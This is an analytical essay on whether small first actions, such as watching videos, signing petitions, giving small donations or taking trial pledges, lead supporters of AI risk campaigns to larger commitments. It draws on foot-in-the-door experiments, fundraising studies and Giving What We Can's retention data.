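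Very few of these views came from outside YouTube. In a retrospective on the two videos, 80,000 Hours reports that outside traffic made up 4 percent of the total for *AI 2027* and 1.1 percent for "MechaHitler". That is still around 360,000 views for the first video, and early sharing may have encouraged YouTube to recommend it more widely. Hank Green, one of the best-known science presenters on YouTube, told followers to watch "MechaHitler" and then watch it again, but the team could see no clear effect on views. Several people did comment that they had subscribed because of Green.

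*AI 2027* cost 11 cents per hour watched, including staff time. The team guesses that an hour of video is between a third and a three-hundredth as valuable as an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website, because viewers pay less attention and fewer of them are people the organisation is trying to reach. On that range, the equivalent of one hour of reading cost between 33 cents and $33. The team also says that it lacks good data on who is watching or whether their behaviour changes, and that it isn't sure what it wants viewers to do.

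A ranking of AI safety channels in September 2025 tried to put such judgements into a formula:

*adjusted minutes per dollar = (views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment) ÷ cost*

The first three terms give the total minutes watched. "Audience" is a score for how influential or promising the viewers are, "fidelity" for how well the video conveys an important message, and "alignment" for how closely that message matches what the ranker wants people to hear. Good channels scored around 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar, compared with about eight unadjusted minutes for a dollar of YouTube advertising.

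The scores depend heavily on the judgements. Robert Miles has made videos about AI safety for about a decade. He received an audience score of 12, against 4 for Rational Animations, a large animated channel, mainly because nearly everyone the ranking's compiler consulted named him first and three people said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Three careers would be a substantial result, but this evidence, like the surveys, comes from people who stayed in the field and remember how they got there. The basic data were also uncertain. One creator, whose short clips had scored 18, recalculated the figure as 389 after correcting the viewing data and using a lower cost, which the compiler disputed.

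Minutes watched also don't measure whether viewers act. In May 2025 a fairly small channel called Siliconversations released *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*, a video made with ControlAI's help. The trick was to email a lawmaker with ControlAI's message tool. The video led to more than 2,000 emails when it had at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations had 1.4 million views, but a creator who spoke to both organisations said it produced far fewer emails. At the smaller channel's rate, it would have produced at least 35,000.

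This is probably because Siliconversations spent the whole video asking people to send the email, while the larger channel's video was mainly about AI risk. A video meant to get emails sent should probably copy the smaller channel's approach. But viewers weren't randomly assigned to the two videos, and a small channel's regular audience may be unusually willing to do what its presenter asks. One person can also send several emails, so one email per 40 views doesn't mean that one viewer in 40 acted. The larger channel's video could still have led to more sustained involvement if even a few of its viewers went on to work on AI safety years later.

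ControlAI has good reason to work with other people's channels, because they can reach far more people than its own. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the videos on ControlAI's channel from 2025 and early 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total, while one episode of Green's programme SciShow that it sponsored had 1.8 million. Supporters who want more people to see a video about AI risk may achieve more by sending it to a presenter with a large audience than to ten friends, though a friend is easier to talk to afterwards.

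### The person who sends the link

Both of the interns' predictions could apply to someone who forwards an article to a friend. Self-perception should be strongest in senders who chose the article and wrote the message themselves. The friend's reaction could also matter. A sender who gets a worried reply has someone to go to a meeting with, while one who gets a joke about *The Terminator* may not raise the subject again.

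Wilson is an example of a sender who became much more involved. Wilson began by talking to friends and family about AI risk and persuaded some of them to read articles, but found it hard to convince people who thought the danger was science fiction. That difficulty gave Wilson a reason to do more. To find out which arguments worked, Wilson turned the most persuasive readings into the pilot study, and later joined the AI Safety Awareness Foundation to run workshops for the public. But Wilson had already become worried about AI and took a BlueDot course along the way, so might have become more involved even without sending articles.

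80,000 Hours could use its own newsletter to test how forwarding affects the sender. It could ask a random half of its subscribers to forward an issue to one friend, then count how many from each half apply for career advice over the following year. If most of its 9,444 yearly applicants are subscribers, a list of 563,000 people would be large enough to detect a rise of 6 or 7 percent in applications. It could also ask applicants to name anyone who had sent them the newsletter, which would give a first estimate of the effect on the friends.

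## Small donations and trial pledges

A small donation helps fund a campaign on AI risk, and a long list of donors can show lawmakers that the campaign has public backing, even if each person gave little. A first gift may also start a habit, so someone who gives $10 this year might eventually give $500 a year.

A group that wants money should care about the total. A thousand gifts of $10 raise as much as one gift of $10,000, but they take far more work to process and acknowledge. If the group wants to show public backing instead, it should count donors, and the amounts hardly matter. Whether people are forming a habit depends on how many give again, which neither number measures.

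Several AI risk groups invite small gifts. The Center for AI Safety accepts cash, shares and cryptocurrency through its *Help us mitigate AI risks* page, which lists no minimum. It says donations will pay for research, bringing more experts into the field and advising governments. PauseAI suggests donating or buying something from its shop, and supporters who wear what they buy also show their support in public.

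Miotti and colleagues wrote in spring 2026 that ControlAI, by contrast, was "currently not set up to receive smaller donations". They invited individuals to get in touch about gifts of $100,000 or more, provided that this wouldn't significantly affect their finances, and suggested that other would-be donors look at ControlAI's job vacancies. They gave no reason for the policy. If the 2 percent of subscribers who act on a typical email each gave $20, ControlAI would receive $72,000, which is less than one $100,000 gift and about 0.14 percent of the $50 million a year it wants to raise.

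If small gifts do lead to large ones, though, ControlAI is giving up more than $72,000. Its supporters can send messages and do weekly tasks, but the next step is applying for a job, with no option to give $20 in between.

### From 1 percent of income to 10 percent

The best records of people in the effective altruism community moving from small to large gifts come from Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give a substantial share of their income to charities it considers highly effective. It isn't an AI organisation, and its donors support many causes. Those who take its 10% Pledge promise to give at least a tenth of their income for life.

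The Trial Pledge is for people who aren't ready for the 10% Pledge. According to Giving What We Can's *What are the different giving pledge options?*, they choose a share of their income, starting at 1 percent, and a period of between six months and five years. They can record their gifts on an online dashboard. At the end they can extend the trial, change the percentage or take the 10% Pledge.

Signing up for a trial pledge takes a few minutes, but keeping it is already sustained involvement. For someone who earns $60,000 a year, the smallest possible trial costs $300 over six months. Trial pledgers have therefore agreed to much more than petition signers, and a campaign shouldn't expect petition signers to go on to larger commitments at the same rate.

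Giving What We Can has published the code and tables behind its conversion rate, which cover 4,892 trial pledges that began between 2014 and 2023 and ended before 2025. In 490 cases (10 percent), the person now has an active 10% Pledge, and in 352 (7 percent), that pledge began no later than a year after the trial ended. The code doesn't check which pledge came first, so a few of the 490 may have started with the larger one. But people who took several trials are counted once for each, so Giving What We Can thinks the rate per person is modestly higher than 10 percent.

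Most people who take the 10% Pledge have never taken a trial. About 9,300 of these pledges began between 2014 and 2024, and the 490 conversions from trial pledges equal about 5 percent of them. In 2023 and 2024 together, Giving What We Can gained more new 10% Pledges (1,450) than new trial pledges (1,259). Even so, the people who did take a trial first may have needed it.

### How many keep giving

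A pledge is only a promise, so Giving What We Can also tracks how many people record donations each year. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, fitted this formula to the records of 10% pledgers:

*share recording a gift = 27.8% + (59.4% − 27.8%) × (1 − 0.48)^t*

In the first year after the pledge, 59.4 percent of pledgers record a gift. The share then falls towards a floor of 27.8 percent, and its distance from that floor shrinks by 48 percent each year.

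| Years since taking the 10% Pledge | Share recording a gift |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 5 | 29% |

People who keep recording gifts average about $8,500 a year, and this amount has stayed roughly constant in recent cohorts. Nearly all of the fall in giving therefore comes from people who stop recording gifts.

Some pledgers who stopped recording donations may still be giving, because reporting is optional. But when Giving What We Can surveyed people who had stopped recording, it found no meaningful sign that most of them were still donating. Recorded donations can also be too high, because the dashboard keeps counting a repeating donation until the pledger cancels the entry, even if they stopped giving long ago. Whitfield's preliminary estimate is that correcting this could lower recorded lifetime donations by 20 percent or more.

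The curve may flatten because giving has become a habit, but selection would produce the same shape. If some people are very likely to stop in any given year and others very unlikely, most of the first kind will have stopped after three years. The remaining group then shrinks slowly, even if nobody in it has become more attached to giving.

### What trial pledgers would have given anyway

Giving What We Can estimates how much money it adds by asking pledgers in surveys how much of their giving happened because of the organisation. It has no comparison group to show what they would have given without it. Respondents who gave less than about $25,000 a year attributed between 55 and 70 percent of their giving to Giving What We Can, and larger donors attributed about 40 percent. In a separate survey of its very largest donors, the estimate was 14 percent.

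Many pledgers don't answer these surveys. Whitfield assumes that Giving What We Can influenced them half as much as those who do, but admits to having no strong reason for choosing a half. After this adjustment, the organisation estimates that 33 percent of what its pledgers give is due to its influence and that they would have given the rest without it.

Whitfield uses the same 33 percent to put a value on a trial pledge. People recorded an average of $2,205 in gifts per completed trial. Whitfield raises this by 14 percent to allow for unrecorded gifts, then multiplies it by 0.77, the share that goes to charities Giving What We Can considers highly effective, and by 0.33, to get $637. Whitfield then adds $1,548 for a 10 percent chance that the person takes a 10% Pledge, which is worth about $15,400 to effective charities after similar adjustments. The total is $2,185, so about 70 percent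 of the value of a trial depends on the larger pledge that may follow.

This larger component is also the less certain one. The survey answers came mostly from people with a 10% Pledge and were about the influence of Giving What We Can as a whole. Nobody has estimated how many of the 490 would have taken the 10% Pledge if the organisation had not offered a trial. Whitfield's best guess counts all 490 as a benefit of the trial. A more cautious version includes only the 352 who moved up within a year, but that doesn't solve the problem, because people who were going to take the 10% Pledge anyway would probably do so soon after the trial ended.

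Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*, published in June 2026, more than doubles the estimated value of a trial pledge, to $5,000, because the organisation found that people who take the 10% Pledge after a trial are much more likely to keep giving than the average 10% pledger. If nothing else in the calculation changed, the new figure implies that a 10% Pledge taken after a trial is worth about $44,000, nearly three times the average. By contrast, 10% pledgers in general are dropping out faster than Giving What We Can had thought.

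Practice may explain this, since people who have given regularly for a year have already fitted it into their budgets and know what they are signing up for. But the trial could also have this result without changing anyone. Suppose that 30 people in a group of 100 would keep giving for decades under any arrangement. If all 100 take the 10% Pledge straight away, 30 percent of pledgers last. If all 100 take a trial first and only those 30 go on to pledge, 100 percent of pledgers last, but the number of lasting donors is still 30.

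A trial could even reduce the number of lasting donors if people who would have pledged for life choose the trial instead and never move up. How often this happens may depend on how an organisation presents its pledges. *Pledge page (options trial)* describes three options at Giving What We Can: 1 percent of income, 10 percent, and everything above an amount the donor chooses to live on. People tend to pick the middle of three options, which would favour the 10% Pledge. But too many options may leave them unable to decide, and the most generous option may make 10 percent look less admirable.

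### Does one gift lead to another?

Fundraisers have long believed that the best person to ask is someone who has given before. Landry, Lange and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Is a Donor in Hand Better than Two in the Bush?* with a new charity, a natural hazards research centre at East Carolina University. It had run only one earlier fundraising drive, in 2004, so the researchers knew its full fundraising history. In that drive, fundraisers approached 4,833 households. Somebody answered the door at 1,755 of them, and 522 gave.

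In 2006, fundraisers returned to earlier donors and visited households that had never given. Landry and colleagues randomly assigned each household to receive a plain request for money or a request that came with a small or large present. When fundraisers simply asked, earlier donors were 19 percent more likely to give than the others, and their donations were about twice as large. When fundraisers brought presents, the researchers detected no difference between the two groups.

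Presents were randomly assigned, so the experiment can measure how they affect giving, but not how the 2004 gift affected the people who made it. Earlier donors had chosen to give, and most likely they cared more about hurricanes than other households did or found it harder to refuse someone at the door. In Landry and colleagues' own theory, a first gift is a sign of what a person is already like. A difference of 19 percent is also quite modest for a comparison that includes this self-selection.

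Landry and colleagues found, more usefully, that later giving depended on how the charity had first won its donors. In 2004, telling some households that donors would be entered in a lottery raised giving considerably, as did sending physically attractive women to the door. Two years later, donors who had come in through the lottery gave just as readily without one, but those who had given to an attractive fundraiser gave less when somebody else came. They think the lottery left a lasting impression that the charity was serious and well run, whereas the appeal of a particular fundraiser didn't carry over to visits by other people.

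The result is surprising, because people who need the chance of a prize before they give don't sound like loyal donors. It suggests that, for an AI risk campaign, a supporter who gives $10 because the group seems competent is a better prospect than one who gives $10 to please a friend. This may not hold for AI risk, though, because a local research centre that helps people prepare for hurricanes is a much easier cause to explain.

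Landry and colleagues also mention an experiment by Stephan Meier that comes closer to the comparison a campaign needs. Meier offered some potential donors a match, in which a sponsor adds money to whatever they give, and tracked their giving after the offer ended. In the long run, they gave less than the control group. Matching is a standard way to encourage a first gift, so the result suggests that a campaign can gain donors now at the expense of later giving. It doesn't show that giving itself put people off, because they may have come to expect a match and seen less point in giving without one.

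Adena and Huck (2019), in *Giving once, giving twice*, studied two consecutive campaigns for the same organisation. In the first, they varied how likely donors thought a further appeal was. Donors gave less to the first campaign when they thought another was more likely. People who gave more the first time also gave more the second time, which Adena and Huck attribute to habit.

The two gifts could be linked partly because generous people give more both times. The varied information is better evidence of whether the first gift affects the second, because it lowered first gifts for a reason unrelated to donors' generosity. If small first gifts lead to small later ones, the donors who expected another appeal should also have given less the second time. But according to *Donors Don't All Look Alike*, a summary for fundraisers on Huck's website, their second gifts "held strong regardless". Perhaps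 they had set money aside for the second appeal, and this made up for a weaker habit of giving. Or the size of the first gift may matter less than implied by the summary's claim that a new donor's first gift "essentially sets the relationship".

The experiment also bears on how campaigns describe the ladder of engagement. A group that tells newcomers their $10 donation is the first of many steps is being honest, but some newcomers may give less as a result.

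### Asking for a penny

The Fundraising Effectiveness Project, which pools the giving records of thousands of American charities, has found in recent years that only about one in five first-time donors to a charity give to it again the following year. Among all donors, the figure is a little over 40 percent. Some of the first-time donors who give again would have given that year even if nobody had asked them the first time.

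Adding the words "even a penny will help" to a request is a well-known way to get more first gifts. Robert Cialdini and David Schroeder tried this in 1976 with door-to-door collections for the American Cancer Society. The share of people who gave rose from 29 to 50 percent, and the average gift did not fall noticeably. The usual explanation is that the phrase takes away the excuse of not being able to afford a donation, since hardly anyone can say that about a penny. On this account, those who do give tend to give a normal amount because a penny would look mean.

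San Bolkan and Stephen Rains (2017) found in a meta-analysis of experiments that this technique makes people more likely to give. Researchers had assigned the wording at random, so this is good evidence that the technique caused the increase. But the experiments measured responses to the immediate request, not giving a year later, so they don't show that the extra donors become regular ones.

The extra donors may be less loyal than the others. They would have said no to an ordinary request, and they may have given mainly because refusing had become embarrassing. If small gifts lead to larger ones through self-perception, a gift made out of embarrassment should have little effect, since the donor can attribute it to the wording of the request rather than to caring about the cause.

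A campaign that tried the technique could easily misread its retention rate. Suppose an ordinary request to 1,000 people brings in 100 donors, 20 of whom give again the next year. With the penny wording, the same number of people might yield 160 donors, 24 of whom give again. Retention would be 15 percent instead of 20, which looks like failure, but the campaign would have four more repeat donors. If only 16 of the 160 gave again, the campaign would see the 60 extra donors in the first year as a success but end up with four fewer in the second.

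## The two-request experiments of 1966 and their replications

The evidence for the foot-in-the-door effect starts with two experiments in Palo Alto, California, which Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser described in *Compliance without pressure* (1966). They randomly chose who received a small request, then made the same large request to everyone, whereas donors choose for themselves whether to make a first gift.

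### The household survey

In one experiment, a caller from the "California Consumers' Group" telephoned housewives from the phone book. The large request was to let five or six men search their homes for two hours, counting and classifying the household products.

Three days earlier, most of the women had received another call from the same organisation. The caller asked some of them to answer a few questions about household soap, and those who agreed were then asked the questions. He made the same request of others but told those who agreed that he was only lining up respondents for the time being. A third group heard a description of the organisation and its survey, with no request. A control group received no earlier call.

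| Earlier phone call | Women | Agreed to the visit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to answer a survey, then the questions | 36 | 19 | 52.8% |
| Request to answer a survey, but no questions | 36 | 12 | 33.3% |
| Description of the survey, but no request | 36 | 10 | 27.8% |
| None | 36 | 8 | 22.2% |

About a third of the women who received the small request refused it. Freedman and Fraser still counted them in their assigned group. This makes the table a fair comparison, because women who dislike surveys were about equally common in all four groups.

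None of the women who refused the soap questions later agreed to the visit, so all 19 acceptances in the top row came from the roughly 24 women who had answered them, a rate of about 79 percent. The 57-point difference between this rate and the control group's 22 percent doesn't isolate the effect of answering the questions, because the control group probably included women who would have refused to answer them.

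But the control group also contained about 12 women who would have refused the soap questions, and nobody knows who they were. If they would also have refused the visit, the control group's eight acceptances came from the other 24 women, a rate of 33 percent. The difference among women willing to answer questions would then be 46 points (79 percent against 33 percent), and the other 11 points would be due to selection.

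The error matters more in the group that was asked to agree to a survey but never heard the questions. The fair comparison is between all 36 women in that group, 12 of whom agreed to the visit, and all 36 in the control group, eight of whom did. Chance could easily produce that gap. Counting only the women who agreed to the survey (about 24) raises the survey group's rate to half, more than double the control group's.

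Even the main result is imprecise. With 36 women in each group, the data are compatible with a true effect of about 9 to 52 percentage points. The experiment also can't show that answering questions works better than merely agreeing to answer them, because the gap between 19 and 12 acceptances could be due to chance. It gives somewhat better evidence that hearing from the organisation beforehand wasn't enough to produce the effect, since only ten women agreed after a call that contained no request.

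### The lawn sign

In the better-known experiment, researchers visited every third or fourth home along a block and made one of four small requests. They asked some residents to put a three-inch sign about safe driving in a window of their home or car, and others to put up a sign of the same size that read "Keep California Beautiful". They asked the rest to sign a petition to California's US senators, either for safe-driving laws or for laws to keep the state beautiful.

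Two weeks later, a different researcher visited these homes and others that had received no small request. The researcher did not know which homes had received which request, and gave no sign of any connection with the earlier visitor. The large request was to put up a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in the front yard for seven to ten days. The sign would apparently hide most of the front of the house.

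| Small request two weeks earlier | People | Agreed to the large sign |
|---|---|---|
| Put up a small safe-driving sign | 25 | 76.0% |
| Sign a safe-driving petition | 23 | 47.8% |
| Put up a small "Keep California Beautiful" sign | 21 | 47.6% |
| Sign a "Keep California Beautiful" petition | 19 | 47.4% |
| None | 24 | 16.7% |

A different person made the second request, so residents were not simply doing a further favour for somebody they had come to know. More surprisingly, people who had been asked to sign a petition about the beauty of California were almost three times as likely as the control group to accept a large sign about road safety, and a petition about road safety itself did no better.

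If that result holds for AI, some people may volunteer for a campaign because they earlier signed a different campaign's petition. But all the requests in Palo Alto were for the common good, so the experiment doesn't show that any small favour would have worked.

Popular accounts often misdescribe the 76 percent figure. Simply Psychology's *Compliance Techniques in Psychology* gives it as the rate among people who had agreed to the small sign, but it is the rate among everyone asked to display that sign, including any who refused. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a blog post for psychology teachers, points out the mistake and adds that the 1966 paper does not give the number who agreed to the small requests, though some later accounts claim that nearly everyone did. Freedman and Fraser reported only that the rate of agreement was much the same for all four small requests.

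The post also raises the question of whether the experiment illustrates the foot-in-the-door effect, since the effect is supposed to depend on agreeing to the small request. But the correct version is better evidence of what a small request causes than the popular one, in which selection could explain some of the result.

A more serious weakness is that Freedman and Fraser assigned the small requests to whole blocks instead of individual homes. Neighbours tend to resemble one another in income, in politics and in how much traffic passes their door, so 25 people from a few blocks are less informative than 25 people from all over the city. Statisticians allow for this with a "design effect":

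*design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ*

Here *m* is the number of people studied on each block, and *ρ* measures how alike neighbours are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). With six people per block and a *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect would be 1.5, so 25 people would provide about as much information as 17 independent ones. On those invented but reasonable numbers, the gap between the 76 percent and the other groups' 48 percent would only just be statistically significant, while the gap between people who received any small request and those who received none would be comfortably so.

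Neighbours can also influence one another. On some blocks, several windows may have displayed the same small safe-driving sign for two weeks before the second visit. Residents who agreed to the large sign may have been responding partly to their neighbours' signs, not only to having accepted a small one themselves.

### Repeating the experiments

Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2019) repeated the household survey experiment in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and 2013. In *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, they report that the small request raised agreement in Ukraine in 2003 but not in Poland. In 2013 they found no statistically significant effect in either country, and people had become less willing to agree. They note that nobody since 1966 has obtained an effect as large as the original.

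The failures don't prove that the small request had no effect. Macmillan Learning remarks that few people today would let a group of unknown men search their cupboards because of a phone call. When almost everybody refuses, a test has little chance of detecting an effect. If 5 percent of people would agree without an earlier call and 10 percent with one, researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With groups of 36, as in Palo Alto, they would usually miss it.

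Finding a significant effect in only one of the two countries does not show that Ukrainians and Poles differ, because the two effects could have been quite similar and fallen just on either side of the significance threshold. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski attribute the results to the procedure's closeness to real life, presumably meaning that its success depends on how people in a particular time and place treat strangers who telephone.

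Dariusz Dolinski had found a clear effect in Poland with a more ordinary request. In an experiment published in 2000, a young man stopped randomly chosen pedestrians and asked the way to a street that did not exist. About 100 metres further on, a young woman with a heavy bag asked them to watch it for a few minutes while she visited a friend on the fifth floor. Of those who had tried to give directions, 58 percent agreed to watch the bag, compared with 34 percent of pedestrians whom the man had not stopped. Watching a bag is a much smaller commitment than opening one's home, and the request came only a minute or so after the first.

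An early follow-up in the United States found the reverse of what Freedman and Fraser had reported. Fish and Kaplan (1974), in *Does a “Foot-in-the-Door” Get You in or out?*, expected an active small favour to raise later agreement and a passive one, which took less effort, to lower it. Among their 151 participants, the passive favour did lower agreement to the large request, but the active one did not raise it.

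This is one of the few two-request experiments to support the pessimistic intern, and its result is especially discouraging for campaigns whose first action is a single tap on a phone. But 151 people divided among several conditions is a small sample. Later experiments are better evidence on whether very easy requests usually backfire, and on average they suggest the opposite.

### The average effect

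Arthur Beaman and colleagues (1983), Edward Fern and colleagues (1986) and Jerry Burger (1999) pooled the experiments in meta-analyses, and all three found that a small first request tends to increase agreement to a larger one. The later reviews covered much of the same research as the earlier ones, so their findings are not independent.

In *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984) estimated that even under the best conditions, the effect was a correlation of *r* = .17. A correlation of 0 would mean that the first request made no difference, and a correlation of 1 would mean that everyone who received it agreed to the larger request and nobody else did. The effect appeared only when the requests were for a good cause.

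For two groups of equal size, the correlation is related to the percentages as follows:

*r = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ (2 × √(a × (1 − a)))*

In this formula, *p₁* is the share who agree after a small request, *p₀* is the share who agree without one, and *a* is the average of the two. When half of all participants agree, an *r* of .17 means that 58.5 percent agree after a small request and 41.5 percent agree without one, a difference of 17 points. In the household survey experiment, 22 percent of the control group agreed, so an *r* of .17 would mean a rise to about 38 percent. Agreement actually rose to 53 percent, which corresponds to an *r* of about .32. For the small safe-driving sign, *r* was about .59.

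The two famous results are therefore roughly 2 and 3.5 times the average from later work. Small experiments often produce results like this because their estimates vary widely, and the most striking ones are the most likely to become famous.

A campaign can't safely use the formula to predict its results, because the formula gives strange answers when few people agree. The table below compares it with another way of applying the average to new situations, which assumes that the small request doubles the odds of agreement (the number who agree divided by the number who refuse). The two methods give nearly the same answer when agreement is common.

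| Agree without a small request | Agree after one, if *r* stays at .17 | Agree after one, if the odds double |
|---|---|---|
| 41.5% | 58.5% | 58.7% |
| 22% | 38% | 36% |
| 5% | 15% | 10% |
| 1% | 8% | 2% |

In the bottom row, a campaign with 180,000 subscribers would gain about 12,700 active supporters by one method and about 1,800 by the other. The lower figure is much more believable, because the higher one requires an eightfold rise in agreement, and even the small safe-driving sign raised agreement only by a factor of four and a half. Both figures are guesses, though, since the experiments used requests that far more than 1 percent of people accept.

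Ferguson and colleagues made the most recent estimate, averaging 37 foot-in-the-door comparisons that used a charitable or helpful request. The average effect was 0.44 standard deviations, or an *r* of about .21, which is a little more than a doubling of the odds. This is close to the 1984 estimate, so the effect is unlikely to be just a result of how one team chose its studies.

The average combines very different results. Ferguson and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between experiments with a standard deviation of 0.35. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one in ten is negative, meaning that the small request makes people less likely to agree to the large one. Fish and Kaplan may have found such a case, or their result may be due to chance.

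The experiments were also small, averaging about 90 participants per comparison. If a small request raises agreement from 22 to 38 percent, an experiment with 45 people in each group has only about a 40 percent chance of detecting it. Individual failures to replicate are therefore expected even if the average effect is right.

With small experiments, the average can also easily be too high, because journals have tended to prefer positive results and researchers may never have published the others. Ferguson and colleagues looked for unpublished work, which makes up 58 of the 217 results in their full analysis. But none of it is older than 2010, while half of the foot-in-the-door comparisons date from 2006 or before. The analysis is therefore still missing any failed experiments from the 1970s and 1980s that psychologists never published.

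The meta-analyses disagree about whether the first request should be demanding. Dillard and colleagues found no sign that more effortful first requests worked better, whereas Burger found that larger ones did. Both compared experiments that differed in many other ways, so neither result is strong evidence about whether an AI campaign would lose anything by cutting its first action from five minutes to one. Dillard and colleagues also found that giving people an incentive for the first favour mattered, and later reviews agree that payment weakens the effect, though this is unlikely to be a problem for petitions.

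### From a lawn sign to a campaign

The large requests in Palo Alto came three days or two weeks after the small ones. Dillard and colleagues found that the effect did not depend on the delay, and Beaman's and Fern's reviews found that timing made little difference. That is encouraging, but the reviewers could compare only the delays experimenters had used, mostly minutes, days or weeks. Open Phil's advisers usually noticed people only after years.

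The newest meta-analysis doesn't help with this question because Ferguson and colleagues included only experiments in which both acts took place in the same session. They reasoned that anything good or bad people did in between might have changed their later behaviour. The rule is sensible for isolating the effect of one act, but it would exclude both of Freedman and Fraser's experiments. The 0.44 therefore describes what people do shortly after a small favour, while a campaign's supporters may have had months to forget theirs.

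The experiments also mostly measured a single agreement. A woman who agreed to a two-hour visit made a real concession, and she might be as willing to attend one meeting with a Member of Parliament. A large lawn sign stays up longer than a meeting lasts, but it takes no further effort from the resident once it is up. Weekly volunteering requires people to make the choice again each week, often when there is something more pleasant to do.

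People also agree to requests more often than they carry them out. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* covers the opposite technique, in which someone makes a very large request, expecting a refusal, and then a smaller one. The technique's correlation with compliance was .14 when researchers recorded whether people said yes and .08 when they recorded what people did. If about half of participants agree, these correspond to gains of about 14 and 8 percentage points. The foot-in-the-door effect may not shrink by the same amount, but a campaign should expect fewer people to turn up than say they will.

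Freedman and Fraser also approached people who had shown no interest in household surveys or road signs. Visitors to MicroCommit or PauseAI's website have usually gone looking for something to do about AI, or followed a link from someone who has. A small request may make less difference to them because they are already willing to do more, or it may make more difference if they have been worried for some time and only need a place to start. Experiments on randomly chosen strangers can't distinguish these possibilities.

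Finally, the Palo Alto residents who put a three-inch sign in the window had no reason to expect a later request to display one big enough to hide the house. Newcomers to PauseAI can see its larger requests before they sign anything, and the Palo Alto results don't show whether a small request has the same effect on people who know what may follow.

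## Why agreeing once might change what people agree to next

Freedman and Fraser's experiments showed that a small request could make people more willing to grant a large one, but not why. They guessed that people who agree to the first request start to see themselves as the sort of person who does such things. Psychologists have since proposed several other explanations, with different implications for how to run a campaign. If people are responding to what they did, a campaign should make the first action meaningful and never pay people to do it. If they are responding to the person who asked, the same organiser should make the next request.

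### Obligation and lost excuses

Feeling obliged to the person asking doesn't seem to fully explain the effect. It is awkward to turn down a caller after a friendly conversation about soap, but the effect persisted in the lawn-sign experiment and in Dolinski's experiment in Poland, where different people made the two requests. Obligation may still add to the effect in a real campaign, because volunteers often hear from the same organiser every week.

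Agreeing once might also take away an excuse for refusing later. Someone who has just answered a survey can't easily say "I never do surveys". But people only have to convince the person asking, so losing an excuse should matter only if that person knows about the first favour. The second visitor in the lawn-sign experiment gave no sign of knowing. The explanation could still hold if people also need to convince themselves, but then it is hard to distinguish from a wish to be consistent.

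### What a refusal should do

Self-perception theory, which Daryl Bem proposed in the 1960s, should apply to refusals as well as agreements. If most people in a group refuse a first request, the group should therefore be less willing to agree to the next one than a group that received no first request.

Mark Snyder and Michael Cunningham tested this by telephone in 1975. They asked some people to answer eight survey questions, which most agreed to do, and others to answer 50, which most refused. A different caller later asked both groups, and a control group that had received no earlier call, to answer 30 questions. Of the people first asked to answer eight questions, 52 percent agreed, compared with 33 percent of the control group and 22 percent of those first asked to answer 50.

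Self-perception theory predicts this order, but the evidence that refusing lowers later agreement is weak. Even with 60 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of 11 points. A request to answer 50 questions may also have annoyed people or put them off surveys without changing how they saw themselves.

Robert Cialdini and colleagues found a larger fall in an experiment published the same year. They asked students to counsel young offenders for two hours a week over at least two years, and the students refused. When a different person then asked them to help take a group of young offenders to the zoo, about 11 percent agreed, compared with 32 percent of students who had heard only the zoo request. But when the same person made both requests, 56 percent agreed, probably because the students saw the smaller request as a concession and felt they should make one in return. Self-perception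 alone can't explain that rise. A campaign that opens by asking newcomers to start a local chapter might make them more likely to agree to its own smaller follow-up request, but less likely to agree to a request from the next organisation that contacts them.

A more direct test is to measure whether people's view of themselves changes and whether this leads them to agree. In 1995, Donald Gorassini and James Olson found that a first favour could make people think of themselves as more helpful, but that this change didn't make them more likely to grant the second request. In 2003, Jerry Burger and David Caldwell found more support for the theory. Students who signed a petition about homelessness were more likely to agree two days later to help with a food drive, but not if the researchers had paid them a dollar to sign, which gave them another explanation for signing.

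### Consistency and dissonance

Cialdini's explanation is that people want to be consistent and to look consistent to others, which could affect signers even if they learn nothing about themselves. If this is right, the effect should be stronger in people who care more about consistency. Cialdini, Melanie Trost and Jason Newsom wrote a questionnaire to measure this preference and in 1995 reported a foot-in-the-door effect among high scorers but not low scorers. Rosanna Guadagno and colleagues later found that reminding low scorers of their earlier help could make them less likely to help again. High scorers may also differ in other ways, though, such as being more obliging.

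Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance holds that conflicting thoughts are uncomfortable and that people try to relieve the discomfort by changing one of them. Someone who has signed a statement on the danger of extinction from AI and then refuses to spend an hour on the problem may feel this discomfort. They could relieve it by volunteering or by deciding that the statement was exaggerated, so dissonance could lead supporters further into a campaign or away from it.

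Dissonance theory also fits five-minute actions poorly, because people who sign a petition they agree with have done nothing that conflicts with their beliefs. Russell Fazio, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper proposed in 1977 that dissonance explains how attitudes change after people act against their views, while self-perception explains how they change after people do something they already find acceptable. Most actions that AI risk campaigns request are ones that the people taking them already find acceptable.

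Early in the history of dissonance theory, Jack Brehm, Arthur Cohen and others came to see free choice as necessary for attitude change, according to FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, a resource from a group that promotes reproducible research. People who act freely have to explain the act to themselves because they can't blame orders. The theory therefore predicts that reminding people they may refuse will affect their attitudes afterwards. If it makes no difference, something is wrong with the theory or with the usual way of testing it.

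### Five minutes in favour of higher fees

In the usual test, students write an essay against their own opinion. A 1983 experiment of this kind by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper had only 30 participants and found a very large effect of 2.4 standard deviations. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated a modified version of it in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. They recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries and included 3,822 in the main analysis.

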